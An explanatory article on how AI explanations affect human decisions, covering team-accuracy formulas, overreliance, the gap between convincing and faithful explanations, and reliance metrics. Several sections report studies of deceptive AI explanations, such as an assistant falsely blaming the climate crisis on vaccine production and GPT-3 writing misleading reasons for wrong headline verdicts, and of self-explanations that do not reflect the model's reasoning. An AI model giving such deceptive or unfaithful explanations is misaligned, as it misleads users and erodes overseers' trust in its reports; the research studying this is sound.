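# Learning explanations that improve human-AI decisions, and how convincing explanations differ from accurate ones

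## Human-AI decision teams and what explanations are for

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system proposes an answer, called the *recommendation*, and a person, called the *user*, makes the final decision to accept or reject it. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives the examples of doctors who consult a system that predicts hospital readmission and judges who consult one that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Many of these systems also explain their recommendations, which is meant to help users decide better but often doesn't. An explanation can make people accept recommendations more often without helping them tell the right ones from the wrong ones. Some researchers therefore now train explanations on their effect on human decisions, whereas earlier training aimed at explanations that people like.

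In one example of a human-AI decision team, a dermatologist looks at a magnified photograph of a skin lesion to decide whether it is a melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or a nevus (an ordinary mole). An AI system that has processed the same photograph recommends "melanoma" and explains why, perhaps by marking a region of the lesion and naming a suspicious pattern there. The doctor then makes the final decision. The study *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* tested this setup with 76 dermatologists and 16 images, comparing an AI that gave explanations specific to dermatology with one that gave none. Balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on melanomas and on nevi) was 2.8 percentage points higher with the explanations. A gain of that size could mean that the doctors caught more of the AI's mistakes, or that they deferred more often to an AI that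 was usually right, and the arithmetic below separates these two effects.

### Kinds of explanation

The oldest of the common forms is *feature attribution*, which scores each input feature by how much it contributed to the model's output. The two dominant methods are LIME, which varies the input slightly and fits a simple model to the changes in output, and SHAP, which divides the output among the features using a rule from cooperative game theory. The scores appear as a heat map on a photograph or as highlights on text. Bansal and colleagues, for instance, highlighted the words in beer and book reviews that contributed most to a classifier's prediction that the review was positive or negative.

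Other systems explain a prediction by showing similar past cases. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) built two such explanations for a model that reads chest radiographs: the most similar past case that the model gave the same label, and the most similar one that it gave a different label. The doctor can compare the new patient with both.

Written reasons are arguments for the recommendation in ordinary language. They suit tasks in which highlights would show too little. Bansal and colleagues used them for questions from the American law school admission test, because highlighting two contradictory statements may not be enough for a reader to see the contradiction. Large language models write such reasons on request, often after they have produced the answer.

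A *reasoning trace* is the text that some language models generate before they answer. It looks like a record of how the model reached its answer, and users tend to read it that way, but it may not be one. Few users see the raw text. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic instead show what appears to be a summary.

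All four forms are meant to help users decide when to trust a recommendation and when to be skeptical, as Bansal and colleagues put it. If the explanation makes no sense, the user should doubt the recommendation. A dermatologist who sees the heat map highlight a ruler at the edge of the photograph, for example, has good reason to ignore the word "melanoma". Users of language models likewise look to explanations and reasoning traces to judge how the model might have reached its conclusion, as Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*. Palod and colleagues point out that a user who can solve the problem alone can check the answer directly and skip the explanation, but other users have little else to go on.

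### Team accuracy, overreliance and underreliance

*Team accuracy* is the share of correct answers among the user's final decisions with the AI's help. A team achieves *complementary performance* when its accuracy exceeds both that of the user alone and that of the AI alone. Exceeding the AI's accuracy is the harder requirement. In an experiment on fake hotel reviews that Bansal and colleagues cite, people alone classified 51.1% of the reviews correctly, people with the AI's help 74.6%, and the AI alone 87.0%, so the team did better than people alone but worse than the AI. Some papers use a looser standard. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) requires only that the team be more accurate than the AI.

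A team can fall short because people accept wrong recommendations (*overreliance*) or reject right ones (*underreliance*). A high acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether either is happening. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, gives the example of users who do well merely by complying with every recommendation from an accurate system.

For a task with two possible answers, three numbers fix team accuracy. Let p be the AI's accuracy, h the rate at which the user accepts right recommendations, and f the rate at which the user accepts wrong ones. The final decision is correct in two situations. Either the recommendation is right and the user accepts it, which happens with probability p·h, or the recommendation is wrong and the user rejects it, which happens with probability (1 − p)(1 − f). With only two answers available, rejecting the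 wrong one means choosing the right one. Adding the two gives team accuracy A:

A = p·h + (1 − p)(1 − f)

Schoeffer and colleagues express the same sum as correct acceptances plus correct overrides. When a task has more than two possible answers, this sum is only an upper limit on accuracy, because a user can reject a wrong recommendation and still pick another wrong answer.

The rates h and f count every acceptance, including those in which the user would have given the same answer without the AI. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance more strictly, as the probability that the decision-maker follows the AI when the AI and the human judgment differ. By that definition, a dermatologist who had already recognized the melanoma did not rely on the AI by agreeing with it. The distinction does not affect team accuracy, which depends only on the final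 answer.

If a user cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones and accepts both at the same rate a, the formula becomes A = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)·a. In an example from Schoeffer and colleagues, the AI is right 70% of the time and such a user accepts 70% of its recommendations, which gives a team accuracy of 58%. A user who accepted just as many would reach 100% by choosing them perfectly and 40% by choosing them as badly as possible. As long as the AI is right more than half the time, the undiscerning user's accuracy rises steadily with a until it equals the AI's own accuracy at full acceptance. An explanation that contains no information can therefore raise team accuracy by leading such a user to accept more recommendations, but it cannot raise it above the AI's own accuracy.

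### A worked example

Most users are somewhere in between. They have some ability to spot errors, and an explanation may change how often they accept both right and wrong recommendations. Suppose a user accepts 85% of right recommendations and 60% of wrong ones without an explanation, and 92% and 80% with one. Both rates have risen, but the rate for wrong recommendations has risen more, so the gap between them (the user's *discrimination*) has shrunk from 0.25 to 0.12.

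If the AI is right in 80% of cases, team accuracy without the explanation is 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.760. With the explanation, it is 0.8 × 0.92 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.776. If the AI is right in only 60% of cases, the same two changes in behavior lower team accuracy from 0.670 to 0.632.

| AI alone (p) | Team without the explanation | Team with the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.800 | 0.760 | 0.776 |
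| 0.600 | 0.670 | 0.632 |

In the first row, the explanation helps, but the team still does worse than the AI alone. In the second row, the team beats the AI with or without the explanation, but the explanation lowers the team's accuracy by almost four points. If this user could get 65% right alone, the team had complementary performance only without the explanation.

If an explanation changes the two acceptance rates by Δh and Δf, team accuracy changes by p·Δh − (1 − p)·Δf, so the explanation helps only if p·Δh exceeds (1 − p)·Δf. Here Δh is 0.07 and Δf is 0.20, so the explanation raises team accuracy when the AI's accuracy p is above 0.20/0.27, or about 0.74, and lowers it when p is below that, even if the explanation and the user's response to it stay the same. An experiment with a very accurate AI can therefore make a merely persuasive explanation look useful.

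The example simplifies by holding h and f fixed while p varies, but real users adjust. Schoeffer and colleagues cite work by Dunning and colleagues in which people relied too much on highly skilled AI agents and too little on less skilled ones.

### What it takes to beat the AI

By the same formula, the user improves on the AI's accuracy (A > p) exactly when (1 − p)(1 − f) > p(1 − h), meaning that the user rejects a greater number of wrong recommendations than right ones. This is hard when the AI is accurate. At p = 0.8, the AI makes four right recommendations for every wrong one, so even a user who is three times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one makes the decisions less accurate than the AI alone.

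Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a closely related condition and apply it to seven clinical data sets. Clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then made a final decision. The teams achieved complementary performance in three of the seven data sets. They did not do so on knee scans, where 12 radiologists worked with a simulated AI that was right about 80% of the time. By the paper's count, the radiologists rejected 203 wrong recommendations and 249 right ones. Team accuracy was 77%, slightly above the radiologists alone (76%) but below the AI.

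The radiologists relied on the AI too little, which fits poorly with Campagner and colleagues' description of this pattern as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. When a radiologist started with a wrong diagnosis and the AI had the right one, the radiologist kept the wrong one 84% of the time. When the radiologist was right and the AI was wrong, the radiologist switched to the AI's diagnosis only 9% of the time. The other three failures also suggest too little reliance. Anchoring may be part of the reason, since Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's may anchor on their own. An explanation that made these radiologists more likely to follow the AI would probably have raised their accuracy, but it would lower the accuracy of a team that already accepts most of the AI's errors.

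### Why a person stays in the loop

Even if the AI alone often does better than the team, there are reasons to have a person decide. One is that the person may have private information. In an example from Guo and colleagues, a physician deciding on an invasive biopsy can examine the patient directly and notice things that never entered the model's data. Bansal and colleagues also point to high-stakes settings where law or ethics rules out full automation and people remain accountable for the result. Finally, institutions want someone overseeing the system who can stop it when it fails.

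These reasons can work against each other. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) models a decision-maker who suffers an extra loss when they take a risk against a "safe" recommendation and it turns out badly. A doctor who fears blame for overruling the computer is in that position. In the model, the extra loss makes the decision-maker follow safe recommendations more often than is good for the outcome, which wastes the private information that justified involving a person.

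Researchers disagree about whether complementary performance is the right goal for such teams. Bansal and colleagues argue in its favor that a rational developer would deploy a team only if it adds something to the decision. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, raise several objections. Complementary performance can be established only once the true answers are known, so it cannot guide a user in the case at hand. It is also purely relative, so an unskilled person and a bad AI can achieve it by performing slightly better together than either does alone. It ignores the size of the gain and the time and effort required. And no team can strictly outperform a perfect AI, even if the user sensibly defers to it. Ferrario and colleagues would keep complementary performance as one piece of evidence that a team is reliable,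 along with others such as fairness across groups of patients. They also note that teams rarely achieve it, citing a meta-analysis of more than 100 studies.

The objection about timing seems the weakest, since it applies to every measure of accuracy. The one about cost is harder to answer, because a yes-or-no test treats a gain of half a point and a gain of ten points alike. A further difficulty is that where the law requires a human decision, the AI alone is not an option, so the comparison that matters is between the team with the explanation and the team without it. On that comparison, the explanation in the first row of the table is an improvement, from 0.760 to 0.776. But it also reduces the share of the AI's mistakes that the dermatologist catches from 40% to 20%, which matters to a hospital that keeps the dermatologist there to catch them.

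## Convincing, accurate, faithful and useful explanations

People who call an explanation "good" may mean that it is convincing, accurate, faithful or useful. An explanation may be true, and may even describe exactly how the AI reached its answer, but still lead a dermatologist to accept more of the AI's mistakes.

A *convincing* explanation makes the user more likely to accept the model's recommendation, whether or not the recommendation is right. An *accurate* explanation makes true statements about the case that support the conclusion. A *faithful* explanation correctly describes how the model reached its recommendation. A *useful* explanation raises the expected quality of the user's decisions. Decision theorists formalize this as the expected gain from deciding with the explanation instead of without it.

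An expert can check whether an explanation is accurate by examining the lesion, but not whether it is faithful, because faithfulness depends on the model. Whether it is convincing or useful also depends on the user, so the same text can be convincing or useful to one user but not to another.

### Hard cases

If the ruler from the earlier example made the AI call a harmless mole a melanoma, an explanation that names the ruler is faithful, and it is useful because it exposes the mistake, but it is neither accurate nor convincing. A faithful explanation of a wrong answer does not always expose the mistake. If the model had instead relied on the mole's irregular border, a faithful explanation would name a real warning sign and might well persuade the doctor that the mole was a melanoma. A complete printout of the model's calculations would be perfectly faithful but useless to a doctor.

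An accurate explanation can also lead the doctor to a false conclusion by omitting evidence. The AI might correctly point out the mole's irregular border and uneven color, but leave out that the mole has looked the same for twenty years. Both features count in favor of melanoma, so the explanation is accurate by the definition above, which covers only what an explanation includes.

In other cases, the facts only seem to support the conclusion. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI assistant that blames the climate crisis on vaccine production, citing two processes, lyophilization and chromatography. Vaccine makers use both, but there is no evidence that either causes significant emissions. The explanation is inaccurate, but a reader who has never heard of the two processes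 would struggle to notice.

An AI can also give a wrong reason for a right answer. Suppose it correctly recommends "melanoma" but cites a pattern that the lesion lacks. If the doctor doesn't notice, the explanation may lead to the right decision but teach the doctor something false about melanomas. If the doctor does notice, they may reject a correct recommendation. Conversely, a model that based its answer on the ruler can write a flawless clinical argument, which is accurate but unfaithful.

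A sound mathematical proof that the user cannot follow is accurate, but it does not help the user tell whether the answer is right. Its length and symbols may still persuade the user to accept the answer. An unsound proof of the same length would be just as persuasive, so the proof's soundness does not affect the decision.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

Researchers usually contrast only two properties, *plausibility* and *faithfulness*. The standard reference is Jacovi and Goldberg's (2020) opinion piece on language-processing systems, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Using definitions from earlier work, they describe plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. They objected that many researchers confused the two or didn't say which one they were evaluating. One of their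 examples is a text generator that learns from human-written explanations and then explains another model's decisions. It learns to write what people find plausible, but nothing guarantees that its text reflects the other model's reasoning.

Plausibility in this sense is close to convincingness as defined above, but a person can find an explanation plausible and still reject the recommendation.

Jacovi and Goldberg also show that a useful explanation need not be faithful. They imagine a system that highlights words in a text as the supposed reasons for its output. It highlights random content words when the output is right and random punctuation marks when the output is wrong. Users trust the nicer-looking highlights and so make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. Such a system would need some way of detecting when its output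 is wrong, in which case it could simply warn the user. But users will do better with any explanations that look even slightly better when the model is right, whether or not those explanations are faithful, so better decisions are not evidence of faithfulness.

People also cannot judge faithfulness by reading explanations. As Jacovi and Goldberg note, anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Researchers instead test the model, often by deleting the words that the explanation marks as most important and checking whether the model's answer changes. Every explanation simplifies, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail such tests in some cases, and they ask researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness.

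In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) apply the distinction to *self-explanations*, in which a language model explains its own answer. They describe self-explanations as highly plausible, questionably faithful and potentially highly *actionable*, meaning able to help people make and act on informed decisions. They doubt that self-explanations are faithful because a model generates its explanation in the same way as its answer, without access to the process that produced the answer.

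Herrewijnen and colleagues think the usual tests do not settle whether an explanation is faithful. A language model may still predict whether a text is positive or negative after researchers remove every word that expresses a sentiment, and removing a single comma can change its answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues also criticize how researchers measure plausibility, because the result depends on whom they ask. A layperson may find an explanation full of medical terms convincing, while a doctor sees the flawed reasoning in it.

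### What "correct explanation" means

Some researchers call an explanation correct when it is true of the case, and others when it is true of the model. "Accuracy" is also ambiguous, since Jacovi and Goldberg list "descriptive accuracy" as an existing term for faithfulness.

*The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2024), which reports an experiment on bird identification with explainable AI (XAI), uses a third meaning. It counts an explanation as correct if it fits the species the AI named, even when the AI named the wrong one. In one example, the AI mistakes a Tennessee warbler for an orange-crowned warbler and, as an explanation, shows the three most similar photographs it can find, all of Tennessee warblers. This explanation is incorrect by the paper's definition, yet it points to the right answer. For such experiments, "matching" and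 "mismatched" are clearer words than "correct" and "incorrect".

### Convincing without being accurate, and the reverse

Danry and colleagues measured how far explanations for wrong answers can shift people's beliefs. They gave 589 Americans 20 news headlines each, about half of them true. Participants rated each headline from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI system's verdict, which was wrong roughly half the time, and could then revise their rating. About half the participants saw only a label, such as "This is FALSE", and the others also saw a reason. GPT-3, an early language model, wrote the reasons by completing phrases such as "This is TRUE because", and the researchers selected the best ones.

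The wrong labels had a larger effect than the reasons added to them. Alone, the labels raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points and lowered belief in true headlines by 1.72 points. Adding a reason raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72 points.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. This comparison is weaker evidence because the researchers had not registered it in advance, and because people who already rate a headline about right can't change their rating much when an honest explanation confirms their view.

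Participants were harder to fool about false headlines when the AI's reason did not logically support its verdict. An earlier version of the study, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), includes an example of a reason that only weakly supports the verdict. The AI backs a headline about Newsmax's plans to expand by stating that the network supports Donald Trump and has hired his former campaign manager. Both statements could be true even if Newsmax had no such plans.

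Participants believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the deceptive explanation had a logical gap than when it had none. For true headlines, the difference was not significant. The experiment used only 28 headlines with one deceptive explanation each, so the finding is based on few items, and the explanations with and without gaps belonged to different headlines.

Sorting explanations into honest and deceptive is error-prone. The earlier version, which also used trivia questions, gives the statement that an aircraft's black box is bright orange as an example of a deceptive explanation, but the statement is true.

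Accurate explanations can also fail to convince. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) used 100 everyday questions from two standard test sets. One question was where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the expected answer was the bedroom. For each question, the language model GPT-4o wrote arguments for and against both the right answer and one wrong answer. The arguments added no evidence and only mentioned circumstances, such as that bedrooms are quiet or often shared. People then rated how plausible each answer was on a five-point scale, with five ratings for every combination of answer and argument.

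Arguments for a wrong answer raised its rating by 0.47 points in one test set and 0.45 in the other. Arguments for a right answer lowered its rating by 0.26 and 0.44 points. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues that an obvious answer is "plausible", people infer that it is at most plausible.

As a result, the average lead of right answers over wrong ones shrank from 1.76 points to 1.03 in one test set and from 1.94 to 1.05 in the other. Arguments against the answers also narrowed the lead, as did showing both arguments together (to 0.97 and 1.46). This doesn't prove that people would make worse decisions, because nobody had to choose between answers, and the ratings without arguments came from an earlier study.

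The researchers also had 17 language models rate the same material. Arguments in favor of an answer raised the models' ratings of both right and wrong answers. Developers who use language models in place of human judges could therefore misjudge even the direction of an explanation's effect.

### Wrong reasons for right answers

Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024), in *Don't be Fooled*, studied mismatched explanations for recommendations that were always right. They had 160 people, in four groups of 40, classify photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. GPT-4o supplied the recommendations and explanations, and the mismatched explanations described features of a style other than the one recommended. Participants classified 12 buildings in the main task and then six more without help. Finally, they described the three styles in their own words, and a language model scored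 the descriptions.

| Help during the main task | Accuracy in the main task | Accuracy afterwards, without help | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Recommendation only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Recommendation and matching explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Recommendation and mismatched explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

The AI in the main task is always right, so every rejected recommendation is a mistake and an explanation can help only by being convincing. Matching explanations led to significantly higher accuracy than mismatched ones (p = 0.021), but mismatched explanations did not make people significantly less accurate than the recommendation alone.

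Spitzer and colleagues have only thin evidence for their conclusion that wrong explanations impair what people learn. The nine-point difference between the two explanation groups in the final test has a p-value of 0.085, which is significant only by a lenient standard, and people who had seen mismatched explanations did about as well in that test as people who had seen none. The clearest sign of harm is that the mismatched group scored significantly lower on the descriptions than the group that saw only recommendations (p = 0.046).

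If the learning effect is real, how useful an explanation is depends on which decisions we count. For a trainee doctor, those would include decisions made years later without the AI.

Morrison and colleagues asked 136 people to identify 12 birds, first alone and then with an AI's answer and an explanation. An initial test classified 83 participants as experts and 53 as non-experts. The researchers chose images so that the AI was right about six birds and wrong about the other six. For each participant, half of the explanations matched the AI's answer. The explanations were written descriptions for some participants and three similar photographs for others.

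Matching photographs were convincing whether or not the AI was right. Non-experts who started with a wrong answer switched to the AI's correct answer 26 percentage points more often with matching photographs than with mismatched ones. When the AI was wrong, experts who started with the right answer kept it only 29% of the time with matching photographs, compared with 57% with mismatched ones. When all three photographs show one species, they look consistent, so people have less reason to doubt the AI than when the species are mixed. Written descriptions had no comparable effect.

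Expertise helped overall. With the AI's help, experts were five to seven points more accurate than the AI alone, which was 50% accurate, while non-experts were still less accurate than the AI. But feeling knowledgeable is different from having expertise. In the headline experiment by Danry and colleagues, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic believed false headlines slightly more after reading a deceptive explanation.

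Morrison and colleagues also varied the tone of the explanations. Some used words such as "definitely" and "clearly", some used hedges such as "might be", and some were neutral. Tone had no significant effect on how often people rightly followed or rightly ignored the AI. But each participant saw only one bird for each combination of advice, explanation and tone, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

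### Faithfulness or usefulness as the goal

Jacovi and Goldberg argue for faithfulness with the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. The judge believes the explanation reflects the model's reasoning, so its faithfulness has legal consequences. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst case. If it cites earlier convictions when the prediction depended on the defendant's neighborhood, a defendant who contests the decision would attack the wrong factor, and an auditor might approve a model that deserves investigation. Herrewijnen and colleagues likewise want explanations that help developers, regulators and the people affected to understand and contest automated decisions, and they argue that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

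Other researchers judge explanations by their effect on decisions. In research on decision support, the final measure is usually how well users perform their task. Guo and colleagues take this view in *Explanations are a Means to an End*. By this standard, a faithful explanation that changes no decisions has no value. Herrewijnen and colleagues agree in part, since a faithful explanation can be too technical to act on.

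They also recommend that decision-makers treat a self-explanation as an argument to evaluate rather than as an account of how the model reached its conclusion. This fits poorly with their claim that the benefits of an explanation depend on its faithfulness. If an explanation cites a lesion's irregular border, the dermatologist can evaluate that argument by looking at the border, whether or not the model relied on it. Faithfulness matters more when the user cannot check the argument and has to judge the model, or when the question is how the model will perform on future patients.

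The two goals conflict when researchers alter explanations to improve decisions, as some have done. An altered explanation may help a dermatologist catch more of the AI's mistakes, but it would mislead a regulator who relied on it to investigate how the system works.

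## Measuring whether an explanation informs or only persuades

An explanation informs users if it helps them tell right recommendations from wrong ones, and merely persuades them if it makes them more willing to accept both. Acceptance rates, reported trust and the quality of users' final decisions are easy to measure, but none of them alone can distinguish the two effects.

The acceptance rate rises whether users stop rejecting right recommendations or start accepting wrong ones. Trust ratings are even less informative. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on the AI did follow its advice more often, but participants' answers accounted for only 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. Even a rating that predicted acceptance perfectly would not distinguish right advice from wrong. Still,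 20 of the 22 studies in the review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* collected ratings of trust, confidence or similar impressions, usually alongside measures of behavior.

Overall accuracy can rise just because users accept more advice from an AI that is usually right, as the team accuracy formula implies. For example, in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised a combined score for following right advice and overriding wrong advice by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. But people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference consistent with chance (p = 0.515). Explanations made people follow the AI more, and this effect did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice. The paper warns against reading the higher score as a sign that people got better at telling right advice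 from wrong.

Researchers therefore need to report the acceptance rates for right recommendations (h) and wrong recommendations (f) separately. They also need enough wrong recommendations to estimate f. If each person judges 20 cases and the AI is 90% accurate, each person sees only two wrong recommendations.

### Willingness to accept and ability to discriminate

Discrimination (h − f) is the simplest summary of the two rates, but it can change when only the user's willingness to accept changes. If a user accepts almost everything, h and f are both close to 1, so the difference between them is small however good the user's judgment is.

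Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, separates ability from willingness. It assumes that each recommendation gives the user an impression of how right it seems, and that the user accepts if the impression is strong enough. Right recommendations seem more right on average, but the two sets of impressions overlap. If both follow normal distributions with the same spread, the acceptance rates determine two numbers:

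d′ = z(h) − z(f)

c = −½ [z(h) + z(f)]

Here z converts a rate into standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The *sensitivity* d′ is the distance between the two distributions and measures how well the user can tell right from wrong. The *bias* c measures the tendency to reject, so it is negative for users who tend to accept. Because z is infinite for rates of exactly 0 or 1, researchers adjust such rates slightly. For example, *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) replaces them with 0.5/n and (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of trials.

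In the earlier worked example, the explanation raised the user's acceptance rate from 85% to 92% for right recommendations and from 60% to 80% for wrong ones. Sensitivity fell from 0.78 to 0.56 and bias from −0.65 to −1.12, so the user became worse at telling right recommendations from wrong ones and more willing to accept either. If the explanation had changed only the bias, by the same amount, the user would have accepted about 94% of right recommendations and 77% of wrong ones. Discrimination, the difference between the two rates, would then have dropped from 0.25 to 0.17 even though the user's ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones had not changed.

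In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) applied this model to existing experiments on decisions made with AI advice. In the hotel-review experiment mentioned earlier, where the AI was far more accurate than unaided people, participants had low sensitivity and followed the AI too rarely. Accepting more of its advice would have made them more accurate, even with the same sensitivity. Across 16 conditions that added explanations or similar information to the advice, Berger and colleagues found no clear pattern in either sensitivity or bias.

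### Measures that need the user's first answer

In many experiments, users give their own answer before they see the AI's, and can then revise it. This lets researchers exclude cases in which the user would have given the AI's answer anyway. Twenty of the 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* used this procedure.

Researchers can then calculate *relative AI reliance* (RAIR) and *relative self-reliance* (RSR), which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) repeats their definitions, and *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) lists both measures with two cruder ones.

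| Measure | Cases counted | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final decision matches the AI's | All decisions |
| Switch fraction | User switches to the AI's answer | Cases in which the user first disagreed with the AI |
| Relative AI reliance | User ends with the right answer | Cases in which the user was first wrong and the AI was right |
| Relative self-reliance | User keeps the right answer | Cases in which the user was first right and the AI was wrong |

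On a question with two answers, RAIR is the rate at which people accept the AI's right recommendations when they initially disagree with it, and 1 − RSR is the rate at which they accept its wrong ones. The difference between these rates, RAIR + RSR − 1, measures how well people discriminate between right and wrong recommendations when they disagree. The radiologists studied by Campagner and colleagues rarely changed their diagnoses. They had a RAIR of 16% and an RSR of 91%, so their discrimination was 0.07. In the ten data sets that Berger and colleagues analyzed, RAIR was 34% and RSR was 80%, so discrimination was 0.14.

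An explanation that only persuades should raise RAIR and lower RSR. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of research on explanations in AI-assisted decisions, reports that Schemmer and colleagues found that explanations affected RAIR but had no significant effect on RSR. If RAIR rises and RSR stays the same, users have become better at telling correct AI advice from incorrect advice. But a nonsignificant result does not establish that RSR stayed the same, and experiments often have few cases in which the user was right and the AI wrong.

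These measures also ignore errors that the user and the AI share. Suppose a dermatologist first calls a mole a melanoma, the AI does too, and a heat map that highlights the ruler makes the dermatologist reconsider. The explanation has corrected a mistake, but neither RAIR nor RSR counts the case, because the dermatologist and the AI initially agreed.

### Two sources of loss

A team can perform badly because the user follows the AI too often or too rarely, or because the user follows it in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* measures how much each problem costs. It compares the user with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the user's own answer and the AI's answer, and chooses between the two answers. Let R be the ideal decision-maker's expected score and R₀ the score from always following whichever of the two is better overall. Let Rᵐ be the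 best score possible for someone who follows the AI in the same share of disagreements as the actual user, and B the user's actual score. Then:

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / (R − R₀)

Suppose a user and an AI disagree on 100 two-answer cases, and the AI is right in 60 of them. Always following the AI gives 60 correct decisions and choosing perfectly gives 100, so the possible gain is 40. The user follows the AI in 70 cases and is right in 45 of them, and keeps their own answer in the other 30 and is right in 15, for a total of 60 correct decisions. Following the AI in the best 70 cases would give 90. The reliance loss is (100 − 90)/40, or 0.25, and the discrimination loss is (90 − 60)/40, or 0.75, so changing only how often the user follows the AI would address a quarter of the total loss.

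The paper applies this split to the law school admission questions in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues. People followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but almost all of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Explanations did not significantly reduce either kind of loss.

The discrimination loss depends on how much an ideal decision-maker could have known. The main analysis assumes that the right choice in each observed case was knowable, so it counts some unavoidable errors against users. The paper's conclusions still hold when it uses a more cautious lower limit for the ideal score.

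### Confidence, and answers that are partly right

Researchers can also check whether an explanation only persuades by asking users how likely they think an answer is to be right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) compared people's confidence in a language model's answers with the model's own confidence. According to Palod and colleagues' summary, people overestimated the model's accuracy when they saw its default explanations. Steyvers and colleagues also found that longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.

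A small gap between users' average confidence and a model's accuracy does not show that users can tell right answers from wrong ones. If a model is 70% accurate and users are 70% confident in every answer, the gap is zero, but users are as confident in the wrong answers as in the right ones.

Most of these measures assume that a recommendation is either right or wrong and that the user either accepts or rejects it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that conversations with language models often don't fit this pattern. A user may agree with the model's argument but not follow its recommendation, or keep one paragraph of an answer and discard the next. Influence also builds over many turns, so there may be no first answer to compare with the final one. They suggest measuring how much of the model's text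 users keep, whether they check its sources, and whether they catch errors planted by researchers. Planted errors come closest to measuring discrimination, because the researcher knows which parts are wrong.

### A test of five kinds of explanation

Palod and colleagues designed an experiment to distinguish informing people from persuading them. They recruited high school graduates and showed them hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgment.

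The researchers assigned about 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. Each of the others also saw either the model's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a one-sided explanation of why the answer was correct, or arguments for and against it. A second model wrote the one-sided explanations and the paired arguments after the first model had answered.

Because half the answers were wrong, accepting everything gives an accuracy of 50%, and merely accepting more often does not help. Discrimination is then twice the accuracy minus one. The reported accuracies give a discrimination of 7.6 percentage points for the answer alone, 12.4 with a summary, 16.6 with a one-sided explanation, and 20.8 both with a reasoning trace and with arguments for and against. The acceptance rates come from a slightly different count and give similar values:

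| Shown with the answer | Accuracy | Right answers accepted (h) | Wrong answers accepted (f) | h − f (points) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.8% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Summary of the trace | 56.2% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| One-sided explanation | 58.3% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Reasoning trace | 60.4% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 0.57 | −0.39 |
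| Arguments for and against | 60.4% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 0.54 | −0.19 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, one-sided explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6 points and of wrong answers by 3.8. Reasoning traces raised acceptance of right answers by 14.6 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. Discrimination between right and wrong answers more than doubled in both cases. These figures don't support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that both are "persuasive but not informative", which they base on the claim that both increase acceptance whether or not the answer is right.

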